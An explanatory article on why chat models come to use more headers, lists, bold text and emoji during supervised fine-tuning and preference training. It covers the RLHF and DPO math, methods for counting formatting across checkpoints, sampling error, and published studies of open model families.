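# How headers, lists, bold text and emoji increase in chat models during preference training

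## What happens to a chat model between pretraining and release?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer with headers, bullet lists, bold text and emoji, whether or not the person asked for them. Each product uses a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which its developer has trained in several stages. One stage, preference optimization, trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model used in their place, prefer to the alternatives. This stage is an obvious possible cause of the formatting, because someone choosing between two answers can choose partly by how they look.

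Take the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?", an example that the researcher Nathan Lambert uses in the RLHF Book, an online textbook that also appeared in print in July 2026. A plain answer might be:

> Keep regular hours, stop drinking coffee after lunch, and make the bedroom dark, cool and quiet.

Here is the same advice with formatting, in the raw form in which a model produces it:

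```
### 😴 Better sleep

- **Schedule:** keep regular hours ⏰
- **Caffeine:** stop drinking coffee after lunch ☕
- **Bedroom:** make it dark, cool and quiet 🌙
```

Markdown is a set of plain-text marks that a chat window converts into layout. Number signs at the start of a line make a header, a hyphen makes a bullet, and a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase makes it bold. A window that does not convert them shows the bare marks. Emoji need no conversion because they are ordinary characters, like letters or commas. The model produces the marks and emoji as text, each with some probability, just as it produces words, and training can raise or lower that probability.

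The two answers above differ only in form. Lambert's own formatted version also contains more advice than the plain one. Real answers often differ in layout, length and content at once, which makes it hard to tell why a person picked the formatted one.

### The training stages

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In one of Lambert's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by scraps of web page text, including a note about the 2009 calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, replies in two tidy sentences.

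Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for a good part of that difference. The developer collects prompts with example answers and continues next-token training on them, computing the loss only on the answer tokens. The stages in this section follow the pattern set by InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). According to Lambert, the standard recipe of that period used about 10,000 SFT examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models. The model learns to use whatever markdown the examples contain, so it may already format its answers before preference training begins.

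Next the developer collects preference pairs by showing a labeller two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The labeller may be a paid worker, a user of the product or an AI judge (a language model prompted to choose). Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the result to a winner and a loser before training. These labels don't record the reason for the choice, so if a labeller picks a bulleted answer because its facts are right, the bullets are still part of the winning answer. Lambert lists formatting habits among the biases that enter preference data this way, and considers them easier to detect and mitigate than biases such as flattery. Sometimes the two answers differ in little besides formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair of answers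 to a prompt asking for the category of a news headline. Both answers read "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one is in bold.

From these pairs the developer fits a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

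Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that labellers made.

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is 0, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. The gap equals the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the higher-reward answer wins. So if an answer with bold text beats the same answer without it 73% of the time, the bold text adds about one point of reward.

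The last stage is the optimization itself. The chat model in training is now called the policy, written $\pi$, because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ sampled from the policy. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures this drift. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient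 $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues write $\eta$). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most RLHF systems still had such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

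This objective has an exact solution, which is worth writing down because it turns a preference for formatting into a forecast:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with reward, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, a prompt might have just two possible answers, one formatted and one plain, with the reference model giving the formatted one 10% of the time. Suppose the formatted answer's reward is 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the formatted answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share goes from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.05$, its share goes to 86%. A slight preference can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. Real training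 runs stop well before reaching the ideal policy, and real prompts have more than two possible answers, so this example shows only the direction of the change and its possible size.

### Where the answers come from

Developers have several ways of pursuing this objective. For formatting, the difference that matters most is which model wrote the answers and when.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference model:

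$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. In the original, offline form, those pairs are complete before training starts. Their answers may come from the SFT model itself: Zhang, Xiong and colleagues sampled five per prompt, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. They may also come from other models altogether. For Olmo 3, another Allen Institute model, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller, as Lambert reports. Any difference in layout between those two models becomes part of the lesson. Either way, the policy never receives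 a verdict on the answers it has begun to write since training started.

Iterative DPO repeats the procedure in rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual loop. The developer first fits a preference model on existing pairs. The current policy then generates several answers to each prompt in a new batch, the preference model picks the best and worst answers to each, and a DPO step trains the policy on these pairs. The next round starts from the updated policy. Implementations differ in what they carry forward. In *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), each round adds its pairs to a growing pool and trains on the whole pool.

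Zhang, Xiong and colleagues instead ran three rounds on separate sets of 20,000 prompts, replacing the reference model with the latest policy at each round. This lets the same bonus apply again from the new starting point. With a fixed reference, a second round of perfect optimization against the same rewards would change nothing, because the policy would already be at the optimum. With an updated reference and $\beta$ still at 0.1, the hypothetical formatted answer that went from 10% to 45% in one round would reach 86% in the next.

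Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic version of RLHF, shortens each round of writing and scoring answers to a single training step. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty and adjusts the weights to make better-scoring answers more likely. Then it repeats with a new batch. If bullets earn reward, answers with bullets become more common in the next batch and make up more of the data for the next update. PPO is more complex to run because it needs a reward model and usually another network that estimates how much reward to expect. When studies compare PPO with DPO, the two also tend to differ in more than the source of their answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO, a much weaker constraint on how far the model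 could drift from its starting point.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. (Fine-tuning the model on the top answers makes it rejection sampling, which Lambert treats as closely related.) Best-of-n therefore isolates how selection by a reward model affects formatting. If a model puts a header on 10% of its answers to a prompt, and the reward model always ranks those first, best-of-8 returns a header 57% of the time. Unlike the other methods, best-of-n can only return something the model already writes, so it cannot produce a header if the model never writes one.

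### Checkpoints and releases

During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These copies are called checkpoints. A researcher can give several checkpoints from one run the same prompts and compare how much formatting each produces. The base model, reward model and training recipe stay the same throughout the run, so any difference between two checkpoints comes from the training between them or from chance in sampling the answers. This comparison does not show which part of the training caused the difference. For example, answers may contain more bullets only because they have become longer. A second run that changes only the reward model can help narrow down the cause.

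Public releases lack this control. When one version of a commercial model uses more bold text than the last, the company may have changed the base model, the SFT examples, the labellers, the value of $\beta$, or all of them. Even documented recipes differ widely. InstructGPT went through three stages, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through four, including two of reinforcement learning with another round of supervised fine-tuning between them. Leading commercial models now go through many rounds that their makers do not describe, and some developers merge several specialized models into one, according to the RLHF Book. Companies also place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's conversation, and a line in it about bullet points can change the formatting without any training.

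The controlled evidence comes mostly from small open models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama models in the study by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, whereas most people use much larger, closed models. A finding about checkpoints can explain a trend across releases only if the same mechanism causes both, which requires separate evidence.

Three questions about the rise in formatting are when it begins, whether it levels off, and whether measured preferences predict it. SFT examples also contain markdown, so preference optimization may be amplifying an existing habit. In theory, the rise has a definite stopping point if the reference model and $\beta$ are fixed. If the reference model changes every round, there is no such stopping point, and little limits the use of headers until every answer contains one. If the theory is a fair description of training, a feature's win rate, its frequency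 in the SFT model and $\beta$ should roughly predict how common it becomes.

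## How is the amount of formatting in a model's answers measured?

Researchers measure a model's formatting by giving it a fixed set of prompts and using a program to count the formatting marks in its answers. Zhang and colleagues used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and another 2,000 that they had kept out of training. Each model wrote one answer per prompt, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, at temperature 1.0, which means it drew each token according to the probabilities it assigned. Their SFT model used bold text in 0.37% of its AlpacaEval answers and a list in 26.96%, or 3 and 217 of the 805 answers.

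A simple counter searches each answer for patterns like these:

| Feature | Pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Header | `^#{1,6} ` | one to six number signs and a space, at the start of a line |
| Bulleted item | `^\s*[-*+] ` | a hyphen, asterisk or plus sign and a space, at the start of a line |
| Numbered item | `^\s*\d+[.)] ` | a number, a full stop or bracket, and a space, at the start of a line |
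| Bold span | `\*\*[^*]+\*\*` | text between two pairs of asterisks |

Counting emoji requires a list of Unicode characters instead. A counter for all these features finds one header, three bulleted items, three bold spans and four emoji in the 19 words of formatted sleep advice near the start of this text.

Studies count formatting in different units. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang count bold elements, whereas a counter that Zhang and colleagues built for their reward model counts bold words. A five-word bold phrase adds one to the first total and five to the second.

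### Share, count and density

Formatting share is the percentage of answers that contain a feature at least once. The count per answer is the average number of times the feature appears, and formatting density is the number of appearances per 1,000 words. The three can disagree, mostly because of length. Suppose one checkpoint answers a question in 200 words with 4 bullets, and a later checkpoint answers it in 400 words with 8:

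| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 400 |
| Bullets (count) | 4 | 8 |
| Any bullets? (share) | yes | yes |
| Bullets per 1,000 words (density) | 20 | 20 |

Preference training often makes answers longer. If answers double in length and the model uses bullets at the same rate, the number of bullets per answer also doubles. A rising count is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model uses bullets at a higher rate.

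The share of answers with bullets stays the same in this example only because the shorter answer already had them. Share usually rises with length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a feature. If every 100 words had an independent 10% chance of including some bold text, 19% of 200-word answers would have some, and 34% of 400-word answers. Once nearly every answer has bullets, the share can barely rise, even if the number of bullets per answer keeps increasing.

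Density corrects for length but can be misleadingly high for short answers. A reply consisting of "Arts & Culture" in bold has one bold span in three words, or 333 per 1,000 words. If the only other answer is 500 words with no bold, the average of the two densities is 167, while dividing total bold spans by total words gives 2 per 1,000. The second method is usually better for tracking a model because it keeps a few very short replies from dominating the result.

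In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) reports features per 1,000 words for twelve chat models, but gives raw totals when comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words and the chat model 5 in 9,241, which works out to 3.4 and 0.5 per 1,000 words. Each total comes from only ten essays, so one heavily formatted essay could account for much of the base model's total. Freeburg warns that individual samples vary a lot.

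An average also doesn't show how formatting is distributed across answers. An average of two bullets per answer might mean two in every answer, or ten in every fifth answer and none in the rest. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead plot the full distribution of counts for bold text, italics, headers, numbered items, bullets and code blocks. Many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, for instance, had no bold text or headers.

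Another way to deal with length is to compare only answers of similar length, such as those between 200 and 300 words. The difference has to be measured relative to the length of the answers. Li and colleagues divide it by the two answers' combined length, which makes 500 and 520 tokens nearly equal (0.02) but 20 and 40 tokens far apart (0.33). They use this measure to adjust human votes for style by regression, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does for an AI judge's preferences, and the same scaling works for comparing checkpoints. Matching on length can also remove too much, because formatting may cause some of the extra length. For example, a model that has started a bulleted list may add items it would have left out of a paragraph.

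### Prompts and settings

The choice of prompts can change the measured amount of formatting more than training does. A model that uses a list for 80% of how-to questions and 5% of other prompts would use lists in 27.5% of its answers if 30% of the prompts were how-to questions, and in 42.5% if half were. One AlpacaEval prompt asks for "5 Countries that Start with S", and a list is a sensible answer to it. Freeburg's prompts all ask for a 1,000-word essay, which keeps length roughly steady but discourages formatting. GPT-5.4 used no markdown in its essays, but this is little evidence of how much it would use when explaining how to set up a router.

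Some users ask for a table or a checklist, and others ask for plain text. Answers to these prompts show how well a model follows formatting instructions, so they belong in a separate group. Freeburg repeated the essay prompts with an instruction to write only flowing prose without markdown. Eleven of the twelve models then used no formatting features, and Claude Haiku 3.5 dropped from 5.4 per 1,000 words to 0.9.

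The system prompt and any personality setting must be the same for every checkpoint, or absent from all of them. Apps add their own system prompts, so formatting measured through a developer's programming interface (API) may not match what people see in the developer's app. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use markdown through the API, but Scale AI still showed people the models' raw output.

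The maximum output length also affects the formatting count, but is easier to overlook. Zhang et al. and Freeburg both set it at 2,048 tokens, around 1,500 English words. As answers grow during training, more of them reach this limit and lose their last section, including any header or bullets, so the count levels off. Recording how many answers reach the limit is enough to detect this.

### False matches and missed ones

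Code causes most of the false matches. A comment in Python starts with a number sign and a space, like a header, and the expression `2**3 + 4**2` contains what looks like a bold "3 + 4". The usual remedy is to delete code blocks before counting. But models mark the start and end of a block with a line of three backticks, and they sometimes omit the closing line. *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark of markdown output, lists unbalanced code blocks among the common errors of language models. An answer cut off at the token limit can also lack the closing line. A counter that deletes only complete blocks will then count the comments in the unfinished one as headers.

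Scale AI instead uses a markdown parser, as chat windows do, to turn the answer into a tree of elements, then counts the elements. This handles code properly and ignores a stray asterisk in the middle of a sentence, but the count depends on the parser's rules. If a code block never closes, most parsers treat the rest of the answer as code, so any formatting there isn't counted. Both methods count a line that begins "1986. " as a numbered item.

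Counters also miss headers written as a line of bold text without number signs, which many answers use. If a model switched to that style, its header count would collapse even though its answers looked much the same. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) had to define a heading when it used Google's Gemma 3 27B to check whether translations had kept the original markdown. Its instructions required a heading to start with a number sign or have an underline. The paper found that Gemma's verdicts on single texts were not always correct, but that the overall number of failures was reliable enough for its purposes. For headers and bullets, a fixed rule takes less compute and makes the same mistakes at every checkpoint, and that consistency matters more here than being right every time.

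Counting emoji character by character inflates the total, because one visible symbol can consist of several characters. The woman at a laptop, 👩‍💻, is made up of a woman, an invisible joining character and a laptop. A flag is two characters, as is a hand with a skin tone. Unicode's "Emoji" property also includes the digits 0 to 9, the number sign and the asterisk, because they form part of the keycap emoji. A counter that relies on this property will count the digits in dates and the number signs in markdown headers as emoji.

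### Sampling error

Even a perfect counter gives a slightly different share each time, because the prompts are a sample of what people might ask and each answer is a sample of what the model might write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a yes-or-no measurement on $n$ independent prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.27$ and $n = 805$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 24% to 30%. If two checkpoints answer separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2}$, or about 2.2 points, so they must differ by about 4.3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A rise from 27% to 30% could plausibly be due to chance.

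The formula is unreliable for rare features. For the 3 answers out of 805 that use bold, it gives an interval that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small proportions, runs from 0.1% to 1.1%. Counts and densities are not yes-or-no measures, so their standard error has to be calculated from the spread of the values.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints helps a good deal. Some prompts draw a list from almost any model and others almost never do, and these differences cancel out when each prompt serves as its own comparison. If $g$ prompts gain a list between the checkpoints and $l$ prompts lose one, Miller's paired formula becomes, to a very close approximation,

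$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the number of answers with lists rises from 217 to 242, or 3.1 points, because 65 prompts gained a list and 40 lost one. Pairing the answers by prompt lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.3, and the smallest detectable difference from 4.3 points to 2.5. The rise, which looked like noise without pairing, is now hard to attribute to chance. Pairing helps only because so few prompts switched. If lists appeared at random regardless of the prompt, about 330 prompts would switch, and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

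Many of those switches happen only because the model writes something different each time, and sampling several answers per prompt reduces that part of the noise. Miller splits the variance of a score into variation between prompts and variation between answers to the same prompt. Averaging $K$ answers per prompt divides the second part by $K$ and doesn't change the first. In the example, if nearly all the switching came from this source, four answers per prompt at each checkpoint would halve the standard error to about 0.6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that variation between answers is usually the larger part when two models share the same questions. Wang measured correctness on benchmarks, and formatting might behave differently, but the split is easy to estimate from the repeated answers. With four answers to each of 805 prompts, the standard error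 must be computed from the 805 per-prompt averages, because the 3,220 answers are not independent observations.

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the variation between answers, but Miller advises against it because it can change the average. This could severely distort measurements of how formatting changes during training. For example, a model's first token might be either a number sign, which opens a header, or the start of an ordinary sentence. If training slowly raises the probability of the number sign from 40% to 60% on every prompt, the share of answers that open with a header also rises slowly at temperature 1.0, but at temperature 0 it jumps from 0% to 100% when the probability passes 50%.

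Wang points out that a training curve measured on one reused set of prompts shows none of the noise that comes from choosing those prompts. A smooth rise on 805 prompts may be partly peculiar to them, and sampling more answers per prompt cannot show whether it is. None of these error bars include the variation from training the model again with a different random seed.

### Tracking a training run

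Zhang and colleagues measured formatting in the SFT model and again as training went through its rounds. At their batch size of 128, the 20,000 pairs of one round come to about 156 weight updates per pass through the data. A measurement at each end shows whether formatting rose but not when it began to. A closer record needs little extra equipment:

1. Save the SFT model as step 0, then save checkpoints at intervals that start small and roughly double, for example after 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 156 updates. Save more often again after every change of data, reward model or reference model.

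2. Choose several hundred prompts that are not in the training data and sort them before looking at any answers. One group should invite structure (recipes, instructions, comparisons), another should not (a condolence note, a quick factual question), and a small third group should ask for a format or forbid one. An AI model can do the sorting, as it does for Scale AI, but only once. When LMArena (2025), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, changed the model that labels its prompts, the proportion marked as "instruction following" dropped sharply with no matching change in what people asked.

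3. Sample about four answers per prompt at every checkpoint, with the same temperature, system prompt and token limit. Use a generous limit, and keep the raw text so that a better counter can go over it later.

4. Test the counter before trusting it. Li and colleagues have published their code, and LMArena has released 140,000 conversations that come with markdown and token counts, prompt categories and a flag for code. Those counts make a useful cross-check. LMArena also counts emoji in its later work on style, but a few dozen answers read by hand are the best test for those.

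5. For each group of prompts, record the share, count and density of every feature separately, next to the average number of words and the percentage of answers that hit the limit. Words are a better yardstick than tokens, because asterisks and number signs use up tokens themselves.

During PPO, a counter can also process each batch of fresh answers (1,024 in the run by Zhang and colleagues) as it appears, which takes little extra compute. The prompts change from batch to batch, so the resulting curve is noisier than one from a fixed set, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points per batch at a share of 27%. However, it covers every batch and can show which checkpoints are worth examining more closely.

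Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would seem to differ even if nothing had changed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to extend Miller's paired comparison to any number of models on the same questions. This gives a single test of whether formatting changed at all during the run. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints gives a steadier curve. In one of Wang's examples, which compares two training runs on 500 programming problems, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging also blurs when a rise begins, so it suits the later part of a run better than the first few dozen updates.

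## How much formatting is there before preference optimization starts?

The SFT model in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues already put a list in 27% of its answers, but used bold text in fewer than 1%. Any increase in bold text during preference training would therefore start from almost zero. The model could have learned to use lists from its pretraining text, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, or both.

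### Markdown in pretraining text

Web text contains a lot of markdown. Freeburg points to GitHub, where programmers write nearly all documentation in markdown, and to Stack Overflow and Reddit, where users have long written posts in it. Developers who select well-organized text for pretraining probably select for markdown too, though there are no public figures on what proportion of a typical training set contains markdown.

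*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that markdown harmed the performance of a model trained mainly on web data, so Meta's Llama team removed all markdown markers from its web text. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown, describes such removal as common practice and concludes that models' markdown improves mostly during fine-tuning.

Some formatting could still get into the pretraining data. Code made up 17% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens, and Meta used a separate extraction process to preserve the structure of pages containing code. The pretraining text also ran to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues noted in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that people had posted many of ChatGPT's answers online by then. So a base model may have learned some of its formatting from a chat model that had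 already been through preference training.

A base model's formatting is hard to measure because the model continues whatever text it receives. When Sun and colleagues gave four base models passages of web text to continue, the models wrote mostly plain text. The researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder, leaving only the markdown, and trained a classifier to guess which model had written each text. It was right 38.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For the tuned versions of the same models, it was right 77.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the base models' plain text. However, the tuned models answered chat prompts instead of continuing web passages, so part of the gap may come from the prompts. Low accuracy also doesn't show that the models use little formatting, because four models that all used headers in the same way would be hard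 to tell apart.

The amount of formatting measured in a base model depends partly on its prompt. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed each base model three example answers before the real question, once with the markdown left in the examples and once with it removed. They treat the base models only as a reference point because the later checkpoints needed no examples.

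### Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning

Freeburg's test of Llama 3.1 8B is the most direct published comparison of a base model with its chat version. Both versions wrote essays on the same ten topics, on the same computer and with their weights compressed in the same way. Tuning lowered the number of markdown features from 28 to 5 in samples of similar length.

This result is weaker than the careful matching makes it seem. In the same paper's main experiment, the tuned model wrote essays through an online service and produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, or about 19 in total. By that figure, the base model used less than twice as much formatting as the tuned model, rather than about six times as much. With only ten essays per run, one long list could explain most of the gap between the tuned model's totals of 5 and 19. The compressed weights may also have changed the model's behaviour.

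The essay prompts may also affect the base and tuned models differently. A tuned model treats the prompt as a request for an essay, but a base model may treat it as the start of a different document. "Write a 1000-word essay about" a topic could come from a page of homework assignments, which would naturally continue with a numbered list. Tuning could reduce formatting on essay prompts by teaching the model to do what the prompt asks, and still increase it on requests for instructions, which Freeburg did not test.

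The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the training stages. Freeburg attributes the difference to RLHF, but uses the term as shorthand for everything done after pretraining. Meta tuned Llama 3 in several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the released chat model had been through both methods more than once. The experiment does show that a base model can produce markdown without any tuning, and that tuning does not increase formatting on every kind of prompt.

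### Examples written by earlier chat models

Supervised fine-tuning can give a model a chat assistant's layout without any preference training. Gudibande and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their data included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues print one pair of answers, from ChatGPT and the imitation model, to a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms. Both answers have an overview, a list and a summary, though ChatGPT's list is numbered and the imitation model's is bulleted. Almost everything in the imitation model's answer is wrong. Human raters nonetheless judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The paper does not count lists or headers, so its evidence on layout is this one example and a general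 description of the answers as well structured.

Sun and colleagues measured this kind of inheritance, though for writing style as a whole. They fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other on answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. They also fine-tuned two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. At least in these experiments, a model's style depended more on the source of its training examples than on its base model.

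Large open datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) now contain many answers written by chat models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, in which 302,406 of about 2.1 million SFT examples come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of the SFT data. All three had already been through preference training at OpenAI, so their answers carry the formatting that training favoured. Formatting that first appears in a new model during SFT may therefore come from OpenAI's preference training of these earlier models.

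### What the open model families show

Several developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, so researchers can count formatting before and after each one. The *Tulu 3* (2024) report from the Allen Institute for AI links to the base, SFT, DPO and final models at three sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, lists similar sets for Olmo 2 at four sizes and for Olmo 3. The last stage in these families is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

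Qiu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much formatting models use before preference optimization. They sampled at least 30 usable answers to each of 263 open-ended English prompts from Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at every training stage, after removing any formatting instructions from the prompts. They used a markdown parser to record headers, lists, and bold or italic text, but not emoji. They report that many differences in form between the two models became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages changed them unevenly. By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more often in whether they used headers, but their list densities had moved closer together.

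These results describe how far apart the two models are, which is a different matter from how much formatting each one uses. Suppose one model uses a header in a fraction $p$ of its answers to a prompt, and the other in a fraction $q$. The chance that one answer has a header and the other does not is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

A growing mismatch in header use between the two models shows that at least one of them changed, but not in which direction. If both use headers in 10% of answers, 18% of pairs are mismatched, meaning only one of the two answers has headers. The mismatch rises to 82% if one model goes from 10% to 90%, but also if both start at 90% and one falls to 10%. If both go from 10% to 90%, it is again 18%. The paper plots the share of answers with headers at each stage for both models, but does not list the values.

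The comparison of stages is therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning sets many formatting habits and that DPO and RLVR then change them. It does not show how many percentage points each stage adds.

### The history of a Mandarin phrase

A study of a different habit shows what a fuller record could look like. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 open checkpoints from five model families and measured how often the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") appeared per 10,000 characters. Chinese readers often take this construction as a sign of AI writing. The table shows the change at each training step, using only prompts that both checkpoints answered.

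| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| Olmo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

The phrase became more common at all seven steps. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO accounts for about 89% of the total rise in Tülu 3 and 62% in Olmo 2. The increase at the SFT step is ten times larger in some families than in others, so no single split would describe them all.

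Some of these figures are sensitive to which answers are included. The phrase is rare, so a few repetitive answers can change the average, and repetition accounts for much of its density in MiMo. Olmo 2's increase at the SFT step becomes a decrease when answers that reached the length limit are excluded. Peng and colleagues describe the whole comparison as observational.

They also looked for a cause in the preference data. The preferred answers contained the phrase more often than the rejected ones, but only in 86 cases against 75 among Tülu 3's 271,958 pairs, and 253 against 200 among Olmo 2's 376,910. After adjustment for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the phrase. DPO may have made it more common indirectly, for example by moving the model towards a more rhetorical style. Formatting could also increase indirectly, so a rise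 in bullets during DPO does not prove that labellers liked the bullets themselves.

The open models also used the phrase far less than commercial ones. On tasks that also had human-written texts, the 12 open checkpoints ranged from 0 to 1.41 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters, and ten of them were below 0.5. Human texts had 0.94, and five commercial models had between 2.38 and 8.68. Most of the open models therefore used this supposedly AI-like phrase less than people do, even though training was making it more common. If formatting behaves similarly, results from open models could be right about the direction of change but greatly understate its size in commercial products. The commercial models have no public checkpoints that could be used to find out why they use the phrase so much more.

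### How much of the rise belongs to each stage?

No published study has counted headers, lists, bold text and emoji on the same prompts as a model goes from base to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to DPO, so the share added at each stage is unknown. The available evidence suggests that it differs by feature. Much of the list use seems to come from SFT, since SFT models already use lists often and a model can learn the layout by imitation alone. The model that Zhang and colleagues started from used very little bold text, so almost any later growth has to come from preference optimization. Other SFT models, trained on more heavily formatted examples, might start with much more bold text. No open model family seems to have emoji figures for each stage.

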